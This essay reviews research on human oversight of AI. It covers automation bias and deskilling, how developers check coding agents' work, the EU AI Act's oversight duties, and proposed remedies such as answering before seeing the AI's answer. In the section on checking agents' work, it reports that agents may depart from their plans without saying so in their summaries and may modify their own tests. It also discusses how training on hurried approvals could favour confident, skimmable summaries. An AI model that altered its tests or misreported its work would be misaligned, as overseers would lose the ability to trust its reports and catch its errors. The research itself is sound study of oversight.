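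She might rely on her general programming skill, and some of it carries over, but a reviewer may not know where it stops applying. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed a developer who had released a feature in Go, a language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said, while admitting to being no judge of Go. Tanesini argues that people stop checking when they feel at ease. Tidy-looking code can put reviewers at ease when they don't know what a mistake would look like.

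Encouraging this developer to trust herself more would be a mistake. It would be more useful for her to say "I can't review this", as the people in the film experiments did when they had no AI to ask. Some of the Trio participants might have been able to say so. The AI group rated their own learning lower than the other group rated theirs, and participants commented that they felt "lazy" and had gaps in their understanding. If there is still a colleague who has learned the library, a developer who knows that she hasn't can ask that colleague.

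### Giving up sooner after AI help

Reviewing code also takes persistence, because a fault may run through several files that somebody else wrote. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with participants recruited online. The participants worked through a series of problems, and some had help from an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone, and counted how often people gave up.

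| Task | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but anyone with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. They dropped 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the group with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened participants with a test taken before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

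The people without AI had just practised on about a dozen problems, with the right answer shown after each mistake, while many of the others had been copying answers. This difference in practice helps explain the gap, which isn't deskilling because people don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. Reduced effort also played a part, though extra skipping could explain only about half of the gap in each experiment.

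In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The two groups had done about equally well before they had access to the AI, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers started out worse at fractions, though they may have cared less about the task.

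Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to instant answers and never find out what they can do alone. If so, AI help would make people worse at judging their own ability, but the researchers didn't ask participants how confident they were. Participants also faced no penalty for skipping a problem. They took the final test immediately, so the effect might have worn off by the next day.

### A company that doubled its output

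*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company for 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests, or proposed code changes, each engineer completed per month. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of them as the work of AI.

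Engineers often revert, or undo, a change that turns out to be faulty. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. This counts against predictions of a sudden collapse in quality, because reverts should have become more common if AI had filled the company's software with plainly broken code, or if reviewers had quickly lost the ability to keep such code out.

The revert rate is weaker evidence about errors that nobody noticed. Suppose 4 of every 100 changes are faulty, and engineers notice and revert half of them, so two remain. If the number of faulty changes doubles to eight and engineers notice only a quarter, they still revert two, but six remain. The revert rate would also stay flat if the AI's code was good, or if automated reviewers caught the errors that people used to catch. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss some defects and don't show whether code will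 be hard to maintain. Nobody tested whether the developers could still find errors by themselves.

The company did change how it reviewed code. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026, so the number that people commented on rose from roughly 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

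Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI work were as likely as others to get a human review and received slightly more comments. Lack of time is a more likely cause than leniency, since each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle.

Other projects have even less review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the changes people made with AI and merged into open-source software had received no review or comment from anyone else.

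### How developers check an agent's work

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 were heavy users of coding agents, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Most rarely watched an agent while it worked. They preferred to plan the task with it beforehand, split the work into small pieces and check the result. One read and approved every line, because colleagues might ask in a meeting exactly how the code worked. Others used shortcuts:

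- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and reviewed the plan.
- They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's summary or the names of the functions it had written.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the library or language.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary because nobody can read everything an agent produces. Most of the shortcuts encourage weak automation bias, because the evidence of a mistake may be in code the developer never reads. An agent can depart from its plan and may not mention this in its summary. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) warns that agents may even modify their own tests.

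One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. As with the overseer and the AI in the worked example, agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

Even skilled developers found it hard to work on code that an agent had written. One wanted to make a very small change, such as a font size, and spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code first. This developer still knew how to program but was unfamiliar with this particular code. In an experiment by Balepur and colleagues, cited in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well. They lost most of their head start when they had to extend the code without the agent. Unlike a radiologist, who sees a new patient's scan each time, an engineer works on the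 same program for months, so she can become worse at overseeing it while keeping her general skill. Some developers keep part of the checking for themselves to maintain their understanding, according to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026).

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more plans, logs and code than its overseer can follow, and asks for her approval so often that she stops paying attention. Because she no longer does the work herself, her skill and judgment fade. Companies may then use her approvals to train the next version of the agent. If she approves whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and she will check even less.

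The claim about volume has good support. Reviewers at He's company commented on a smaller share of changes as output grew, and Dhanorkar's developers skimmed because they had too much to read (though Passi is an author of both papers, so the interviews aren't independent support for the argument). The claim about fading skill has much less support. Shen and Tamkin found that people learned less, and Liu and colleagues found a drop immediately after AI help, but neither team tested experienced reviewers before and after months of supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the training loop potential.

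Mitchell and colleagues may also be blaming the wrong activity in their slogan. In the Trio experiment, the participants who did badly had handed their work to the AI, while those who questioned its output scored about as well as people who had worked without it. An engineer who reviews an agent's code closely practises reading code and finding faults, so close reviewing may preserve the skill that approving without reading would erode. But close reviewing takes time, and if engineers don't have it, Mitchell and colleagues may still be right about the result.

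They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. He's company did adapt, mostly by having machines review the code as well.

Another objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that companies partly rely on human ratings to align their models, and tired or deskilled raters will reward the wrong behaviour. This is a good reason to check raters' judgments against an independent measure. The argument is weaker where companies train models on feedback from other AIs, a shift they acknowledge.

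### Tests, automated reviewers and proofs

Engineers may not need to read most code if machines can check it. One developer in Dhanorkar's study imagined treating the code as a black box. People would take full responsibility for the tests, and an AI could rewrite everything else any number of times, provided the tests still passed.

Automated reviewers can comment on problems that nobody wrote a test for. They could also save time at companies such as Anthropic, where, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck. A developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* said that "agents and humans catch different types of errors", which is a reason to use both.

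A formal proof gives a stronger guarantee than a test because it can show that a program meets a written requirement for every possible input, not just the inputs tried. A computer can check the proof without getting tired or bored. Human reviewers have little to add for the errors that the requirement covers.

The requirement can still be wrong. For example, an engineer might ask for a program that sorts patients by age, and an AI might prove that the output is always in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list also meets this requirement. Somebody has to notice that the requirement should also have said to keep every patient.

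People also have to decide what they want the software to do, including requirements they never thought to write down. One of Dhanorkar's developers described asking for a trip from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may write exactly that route into the program, when a good engineer would have let the user choose how long to stop. A test that checks for a stop at T will pass either way. In AI research the problem can be harder to see. A program meant to measure a model's honesty might run exactly as specified but mostly measure how polite the model sounds. Automated code checks wouldn't reveal that the researchers had chosen a bad measure or that their results didn't support their conclusion.

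For judgments like these, engineers need to remember less about how to write each line, but they still need to know how programs fail. For example, someone writing the requirements for a Trio program has to ask what should happen if one task crashes while others are running. The quiz tested this kind of conceptual understanding too, and the AI group did worse on it. Better automated checkers could also leave engineers with less practice.

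*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* examines an extreme case in which a woman without formal training in software engineering used a coding agent to build a healthcare platform she couldn't have built alone. She couldn't realistically review all the code, so she relied on automated checks and reviewing agents. Someone in her position may know well what the platform should do for patients, but might not think to ask what happens when two nurses edit the same record at once.

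## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

Software companies mostly decide for themselves how closely people check an AI's work, but the European Union will soon make human oversight a legal duty for some other uses of AI. Its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has special rules for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission expected these to make up 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

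The high-risk rules cover two groups of systems. The first is systems for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, education and asylum decisions. The second is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices. A loan officer's AI credit-scoring system would therefore fall in the first group, and a radiologist's commercial AI system would usually fall in the second. Aircraft have their own legislation, and coding agents as such aren't on the list, so the Act does much less for the oversight of autopilots and AI-written code.

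### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 deals with design. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition of July 2026, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must supply it in a form that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

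- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

Under *Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses certain serious risks. Otherwise, the deployer may organise oversight as it likes.

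The table matches these duties to the steps an overseer needs to complete to catch an error.

| Step | Duties that support it | What the Act doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the evidence | Understanding the system's limits; watching for anomalies | Whether she looks at anything besides the output |
| Forming her own judgment | Interpreting the output; competence and training | Whether she judges the case before she sees the output |
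| Giving that judgment enough weight | Awareness of automation bias | How anyone would know whether she does |
| Having the time and authority to act | Power to override and stop; authority and support | How much time she gets |

The radiologist who sent her patient home against her own reading of the nodule could have worked at a hospital that met all these duties. She had the training to doubt the label and was free to override it. A reminder about automation bias might not have changed her mind, because she hadn't followed the system automatically.

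### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, neither duty applies. The general starting date for the Act was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Lawmakers postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

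Some systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without additional obligations until it significantly changes the design. A hospital that installs an unchanged older model in 2029 may therefore have none of these duties for that model.

The amendments also let the Commission limit Article 14 for AI in certain products if product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so the deployer would still have to find competent overseers.

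### Competence and how to keep it

Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check that they are still competent. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, found much the same gap in the drafts, which named no particular qualifications or certificates. He thought it would be going too far to read the drafts as requiring tests of whether oversight works. He acknowledged that a law covering every industry may not be able to do much better.

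The final text arguably covers lost skills already. Overseers must *have* the necessary competence, so someone who has lost it no longer qualifies, even if she holds a certificate. This reading is sensible, but an employer that never tests its staff without the AI won't know when it has broken the rule.

American regulators are more specific about nuclear reactor operators. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to remain active, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year. Like the rule on pilots' recent landings, the shift requirement measures practice but doesn't show that the operator can still find a fault, though the annual test partly makes up for this. The AI Act covers too many occupations to set one number of hours,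 but it could have required each deployer to set its own minimum and record whether overseers met it.

Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion in which the European Parliament warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgment and "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills". The explanatory recitals of the final AI Act don't repeat this warning.

A separate duty on AI literacy has applied since February 2025. Amendments in July 2026 weakened it, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. AI literacy is also mostly knowledge about AI, and a radiologist can know a great deal about how a system fails but still have lost the ability to recognise a tumour it has missed.

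Technical standards could fill part of the gap. In 2023 the Commission asked European standards bodies for standards on human oversight, and Laux and Ruschemeier want them to refer to current research on how people work with AI. The delay in producing standards is one reason for the new dates, so there may still be time to include practice and testing.

### Does awareness prevent automation bias?

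Laux and Ruschemeier know of no EU law before the AI Act that names a cognitive bias. The choice is odd because psychologists already had reason to doubt that making overseers aware of automation bias would protect them from it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that the bias affected experts as well as novices and that training and instructions had not prevented it.

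Training can still reduce some errors. Skitka's students followed about a third fewer false prompts after learning about automation bias, but they missed just as many events when their aid gave no signal. If the same is true of radiologists, the training will help them question a wrong mark more than it helps them find an unmarked tumour. A hospital would then see its staff rejecting more false alarms and might wrongly conclude that the training had solved the problem.

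More recent experiments better support other measures. Financial incentives combined with immediate feedback led Shaw and Nave's participants to reject more wrong AI answers, though they still accepted most of the wrong ones. Heatmaps may have helped the radiologists in Milan. Both measures went beyond a warning by giving people either information about the case or a reason to get it right.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the awareness duty as a requirement only to notify overseers that automation bias exists. They also point out that the duty falls on the provider alone. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the training and whether anyone holds overseers accountable for their decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers should share the duty, and that the word "effectively"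 in Article 14 obliges both to take measures that actually reduce the bias.

Even this stronger reading would be hard to enforce. One missed error doesn't prove automation bias, since sensible deference also lets some errors through. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could examine the conditions of the work, including the time stamps on decisions. Time stamps might expose an overseer who approves every output within seconds, but they wouldn't expose a pathologist who studies the sample, reaches the right answer and then abandons it. This kind of evidence is therefore better at revealing weak automation bias than strong.

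A provider could also try to comply by making its system express doubt about nearly everything. Overseers might then reject too many correct outputs, harming the deployer and the people whose cases they decide. Article 14 doesn't mention this opposite bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred to tolerate some human mistakes as long as people kept the power to decide.

Whether people defer to AI can also affect which rules apply. A provider may classify a system for one of the listed uses as not high-risk if, for example, it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The exemption rests on the assumption that people who have already made up their minds are fairly safe from the AI's influence, but the radiologists in Milan often gave up correct grades they had settled on before seeing the AI's.

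EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, takes more account of what people do in practice. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the European Court of Justice looked at whether the lender's final decision depended decisively on an automated score, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still be making automated decisions. This could be true of a bank whose loan officers almost always follow the score, however well trained they are.

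### Arguments about the human safeguard

Defenders of human oversight can point to risks for which nobody has built an automatic check. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, mention systems that get worse as conditions change, deliberate attacks, and unfair results that take moral judgment to recognise. Oversight is also one of several protections in the Act, intended particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Some of the aims Laux lists, such as accountability and human dignity, are reasons to keep a person involved even if she rarely improves the result.

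These are good reasons to give someone the power to intervene, but the reasons don't show that they will know when to use it. Gaube and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies can make matters worse. He says people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so the promise of oversight gives officials a false sense of security. Agencies can then adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. According to Laux, Green wants public bodies to justify in writing why they need an algorithm and to produce experimental evidence that the proposed oversight works.

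Even imperfect oversight catches errors, as Green's critics could point out. The median mammogram reader in Taib's experiment found 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed, and without readers, nobody would have found those cancers at that stage. But Green's demand for evidence still applies, because a hospital needs to know that its readers catch 39% of missed cancers, not nearly all of them, before it can decide whether the system is safe enough to buy.

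Laux objects that Green's test needs an agreed measure of success, which exists for deaths and injuries but often not for fairness. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, an AI picks three of ten female applicants and four of ten male applicants for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%. A recruiter might still judge the selection fair after looking at the applications, and European discrimination law relies less on such percentages. Researchers can't score a recruiter's ability to detect unfairness until someone has decided which answer is right. This problem limits Green's proposal when overseers are protecting fundamental rights, but not when they are checking for tumours.

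Laux proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies because elections, courts and divided powers build in distrust of officials. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight: justification, limited terms for overseers, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, legal accountability and transparency. He applies them to people who can change a decision before it takes effect, such as doctors, and to people who review decisions afterwards, such as auditors. Either group may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. For example, an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to go easy on the company being audited, so Laux suggests rotating auditors.

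Laux admits that rotation gives auditors less time to learn how a system works. Article 14 already requires at least two competent people to verify certain biometric identifications separately before anyone acts on them, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. But a second person adds less to a collective decision when both people make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two readers catches 39% of the cancers that an AI misses. Together they will catch about 63% if their misses are independent, but still only 39% if they overlook the same unmarked tumours because they rely on the same marks. Adding a second student didn't reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulation.

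Gaube and colleagues demand less of any single overseer. In a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from several fields, they judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three ways to achieve this, each harder than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails, as the crew of Air France 447 had to. In error detection, the person recognises a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person relies on the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, well enough that the two together do better than either alone. A hospital that says it has "human oversight" could mean any of the three, and they require considerably different skills.

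They also divide oversight into layers. A radiologist corrects individual reports, a developer watches for patterns across many cases and retrains the system, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual obligations. A developer who compares the AI's labels with later biopsies could find a fault that no radiologist had noticed in a single scan.

But Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood, and Gan and Gan point out that arrangements like theirs assume that overseers remain capable over time. The upper layers also depend on what the radiologists record. If the radiologists approve every label, the records will show almost perfect agreement, just as they would if the AI were almost perfect. The developer would need biopsies or some other independent check to distinguish the two cases.

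The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, published in July 2026, applies Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to the AI Act. It concludes that a law can guarantee overseers the chance to intervene, but not the ability to tell when they should. Its example is a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and gradually loses the sense of what is missing from them.

The criticism of what Articles 14 and 26 leave out is fair, but the article presents the decline as more certain than it is. Its lawyer is imaginary, and its figures show that AI has improved quickly and that people overlook its errors, not that anyone has lost a skill. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists showed no clear decline after working with AI, and reading each contract closely may help a lawyer keep much of her skill.

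One of the article's own comparisons also suggests a problem that practice wouldn't solve. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts get about 65% right and the leading AI model gets about 94%. Even an expert who had lost none of her skill would be wrong in most of her objections to such a model, like the overseer in the worked example.

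## Proposals for keeping people able to check

The AI Act requires overseers to be competent but leaves employers to work out how to keep them competent. Researchers have proposed changing how people make each decision, for example by having them answer before they see the AI's answer. They have also proposed maintaining people's skill over months and years through practice and regular tests.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

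Making people answer first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people who might otherwise accept a suggestion automatically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make people stop and consider alternatives.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these measures with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified it correctly 75% of the time. In some versions, its suggestion appeared immediately, with an explanation. In others, people saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

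| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | With a forcing measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Wrong suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 41 points when shown immediately and by 22 points with a forcing measure. But the measures didn't improve accuracy overall. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time with immediate suggestions and about 67% with a forcing measure, which cancelled most of the gain on wrong suggestions. The three measures did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a short delay.

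Participants found the forcing versions more complex. They handled wrong suggestions best in the versions they liked and trusted least. The benefit went mostly to people who enjoy thinking hard. Many staff would probably switch such a measure off if they could.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a study of 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The radiologists in Milan also gave up correct grades they had settled on before seeing the AI's.

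Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested having people answer before seeing the advice of an AI that was breaking down. They asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants who answered first did worse on the last ten recordings, getting 52% right compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

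When people answered before seeing the AI's answer, their first answers were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the beginning. Yet they became less confident in those answers, and their confidence fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants questioned their own judgment when they should have questioned the AI. We would expect this if they counted each disagreement with the AI as their own mistake, because they disagreed with it more often as it got worse. Only six of the 48 reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. However, nobody worked without AI throughout, so we can't tell whether tiredness also lowered their confidence.

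Answering first can also take longer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors difficult cases and a chatbot based on GPT-4. Doctors who answered first scored 82% and those who consulted the AI first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. Answering first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for consulting the AI first. That difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the procedure. The trial provides little evidence about catching errors, because the researchers didn't plant any and the AI was usually good.

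The doctors who answered before the chatbot did then pasted their answers into it along with the case. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently, but saw signs that its analysis drew on what the doctors had written. A doctor may then mistake a repetition of her own opinion for independent confirmation. To keep the two judgments independent, a hospital has to withhold the doctor's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the doctor.

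In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that people never receive the AI's advice. A person and an AI each judge the case separately, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this arrangement using more than 41,000 judgments from ten existing datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to news headlines. It was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice, but needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

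However, when the AI was wrong, the arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice. People who disagreed with wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, whereas the tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. People and AI tended to get the same cases wrong, so the tie-breaker often repeated the AI's mistake. The arrangement was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time and people with AI advice too often rejected its correct answers.

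Answering before seeing the AI's answer may be more useful as practice than as protection against a particular wrong answer. A radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the AI's label keeps practicing, and her disagreements go on record even if she ends up believing the AI. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that answering first could preserve diagnostic skill, but they didn't test this.

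### Training people to judge their own confidence

People's confidence in their own answer affects whether they keep it when an AI disagrees. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, which would reduce a 50% chance of switching to about 37%. People whose confidence better matches their accuracy might therefore make better choices about when to switch.

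*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of improving calibration. The researchers had 241 people guess whether others earned more than a certain amount, a task like the one Li and colleagues later used. To measure calibration, they grouped each person's answers by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. For example, suppose someone is 90% sure of half her answers and gets 70% of those right, and is 60% sure of the other half and gets 60% right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so her calibration error is 10 points.

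| Method | What participants did | Better calibration? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking the opposite | Explained why their answer might be wrong | Yes | More mental effort |
| Betting | Staked up to 10 coins per answer, worth half a cent each | No clear improvement | Unsuitable for many serious decisions |
| Feedback | Made 20 practice guesses, then saw the answers and a chart of their calibration | Yes | Takes time and needs cases with known answers |

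People who used none of these methods had the worst-calibrated confidence, but they rated it as more appropriate than people who considered the opposite or received feedback rated theirs. Overseers who need calibration training may therefore not realise it.

In another experiment, 117 people did the task with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. Those who had received feedback beforehand rejected fewer correct suggestions and were more accurate overall, but they accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who hadn't. When they disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to choose the answer given with more confidence, which led to more mistakes when the AI's confidence was misleading.

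This is a serious weakness for oversight, because overseers need to catch an AI that is confidently wrong. Some of the gain in accuracy may also have come from practice, since the trained group had seen the answers to 20 extra cases. Calibration alone doesn't make a poor overseer better at finding errors.

### Questions and built-in warnings

Other proposals give overseers a reason to doubt a particular output. Jovchevski and colleagues support "Reflection Machines", programs that ask the user why the AI might have made a recommendation, what else could explain the evidence, and what the AI may have overlooked. Such a program might have asked the radiologist whether the patient's smoking history fitted the label "benign".

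*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) recommends "defeaters", built-in signals that an output may be wrong. For example, a medical system that diagnoses one condition could also display the laboratory results that point to another. The paper also suggests warning users when a case is unlike the AI's training data. It discusses NarxCare, an American system that scores the risk that a patient requesting opioids is addicted. The score uses the patient's history of buying medication, which can include painkillers for a pet. A warning that some prescriptions came from a vet would give the doctor a specific reason to discount a high score.

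Specific warnings could be more useful than general explanations of how an AI reached its answer. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task. For example, a doctor needs much less time to check whether a prescription came from a vet than to assess a patient for addiction.

Jovchevski and colleagues concede that their measures take time, so they won't help someone who must decide within seconds. Staff may learn to click through the questions without thinking, and too many warnings could overwhelm them or return most of the work to them. A Reflection Machine could also be biased. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this a smaller risk because it asks questions rather than supplying facts. But questions also direct attention, so a machine that always asks about smoking may lead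 a doctor to overlook something else.

Overseers might also treat the absence of a warning as a sign that the output is right, as Skitka's students did when their aid gave no signal. A system that warned radiologists about half of its errors could make them less careful with the other half. Neither paper tests its proposals on overseers, and Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge the lack of evidence for defeaters.

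Warnings can't remove the other pressures on an overseer. Doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises risk being labelled overprescribers, and may lose their licences or face prosecution. A doctor can know that a score is wrong and still follow it to protect herself.

### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

All these measures assume that overseers still have enough skill to draw on. Gan and Gan ask how much skill an organisation will keep when a machine does most of the checking. In their example, staff review software changes with an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. They use "verification capacity" to mean people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the checker.

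Their model uses signal detection theory, which describes how well someone can tell faulty work from sound work with a number called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Someone with a d′ of 0 is guessing. The share of errors she detects also depends on how many false alarms she is willing to raise:

detection = Φ(d′ − z)

The value of z is 1.645 if she wrongly flags 5% of sound work and 0.842 if she wrongly flags 20%. Φ uses the normal curve to convert the result into a share, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

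In the model, the d′² values of independent sources of evidence add together. People without specialist training contribute 0.25, specialist skill contributes more, and the checker also contributes. The table compares three organisations that have long had a working checker. All three wrongly flag 5% of sound work.

| Checker's contribution | Skill the organisation keeps | Detection with the checker | Detection when it first fails | Ten periods later |
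|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The best checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. When it fails, staff who relied on it detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff who had the weakest checker. They have kept so little skill that they do little better than people with no specialist training, who would detect 12.6%.

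A better checker has this effect because it leaves fewer errors for people to find. Suppose staff have a skill of 0.48 and the organisation could raise it by one unit through training. This would increase detection from about 53% to 64% with the weakest checker running, but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with the best. The training would help much more when the checker fails, raising detection from about 21% to 37%, but in the model the checker fails after only 3% of the periods in which it works.

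Each organisation in the model bears the full cost of undetected errors and chooses the practice and training that minimise its total expected costs. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During checker failures, however, the organisation with the best checker misses more errors, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Organisations that didn't bear the full cost of their errors would keep even less skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bore only 30% of the harm would detect 23% of errors when the checker first failed, compared with 50% for one that bore all of it.

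A regulator could instead require that staff can detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. In the model, this raises costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker and does not change them for the other two.

These percentages come from a model whose inputs Gan and Gan chose to illustrate the argument. The general effect also depends on their assumptions. Some tools make expertise more valuable because only an expert can interpret their output. The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed. Most of the doctors in the heart-sound experiment didn't notice, and an organisation whose staff don't notice won't start retraining them.

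When the checker fails, staff can catch more errors by being quicker to flag things. The organisation with the best checker has an unaided d′ of about 0.856, so its detection rate with 5% and 20% false alarms is:

Φ(0.856 − 1.645) = Φ(−0.789) = 21.5%

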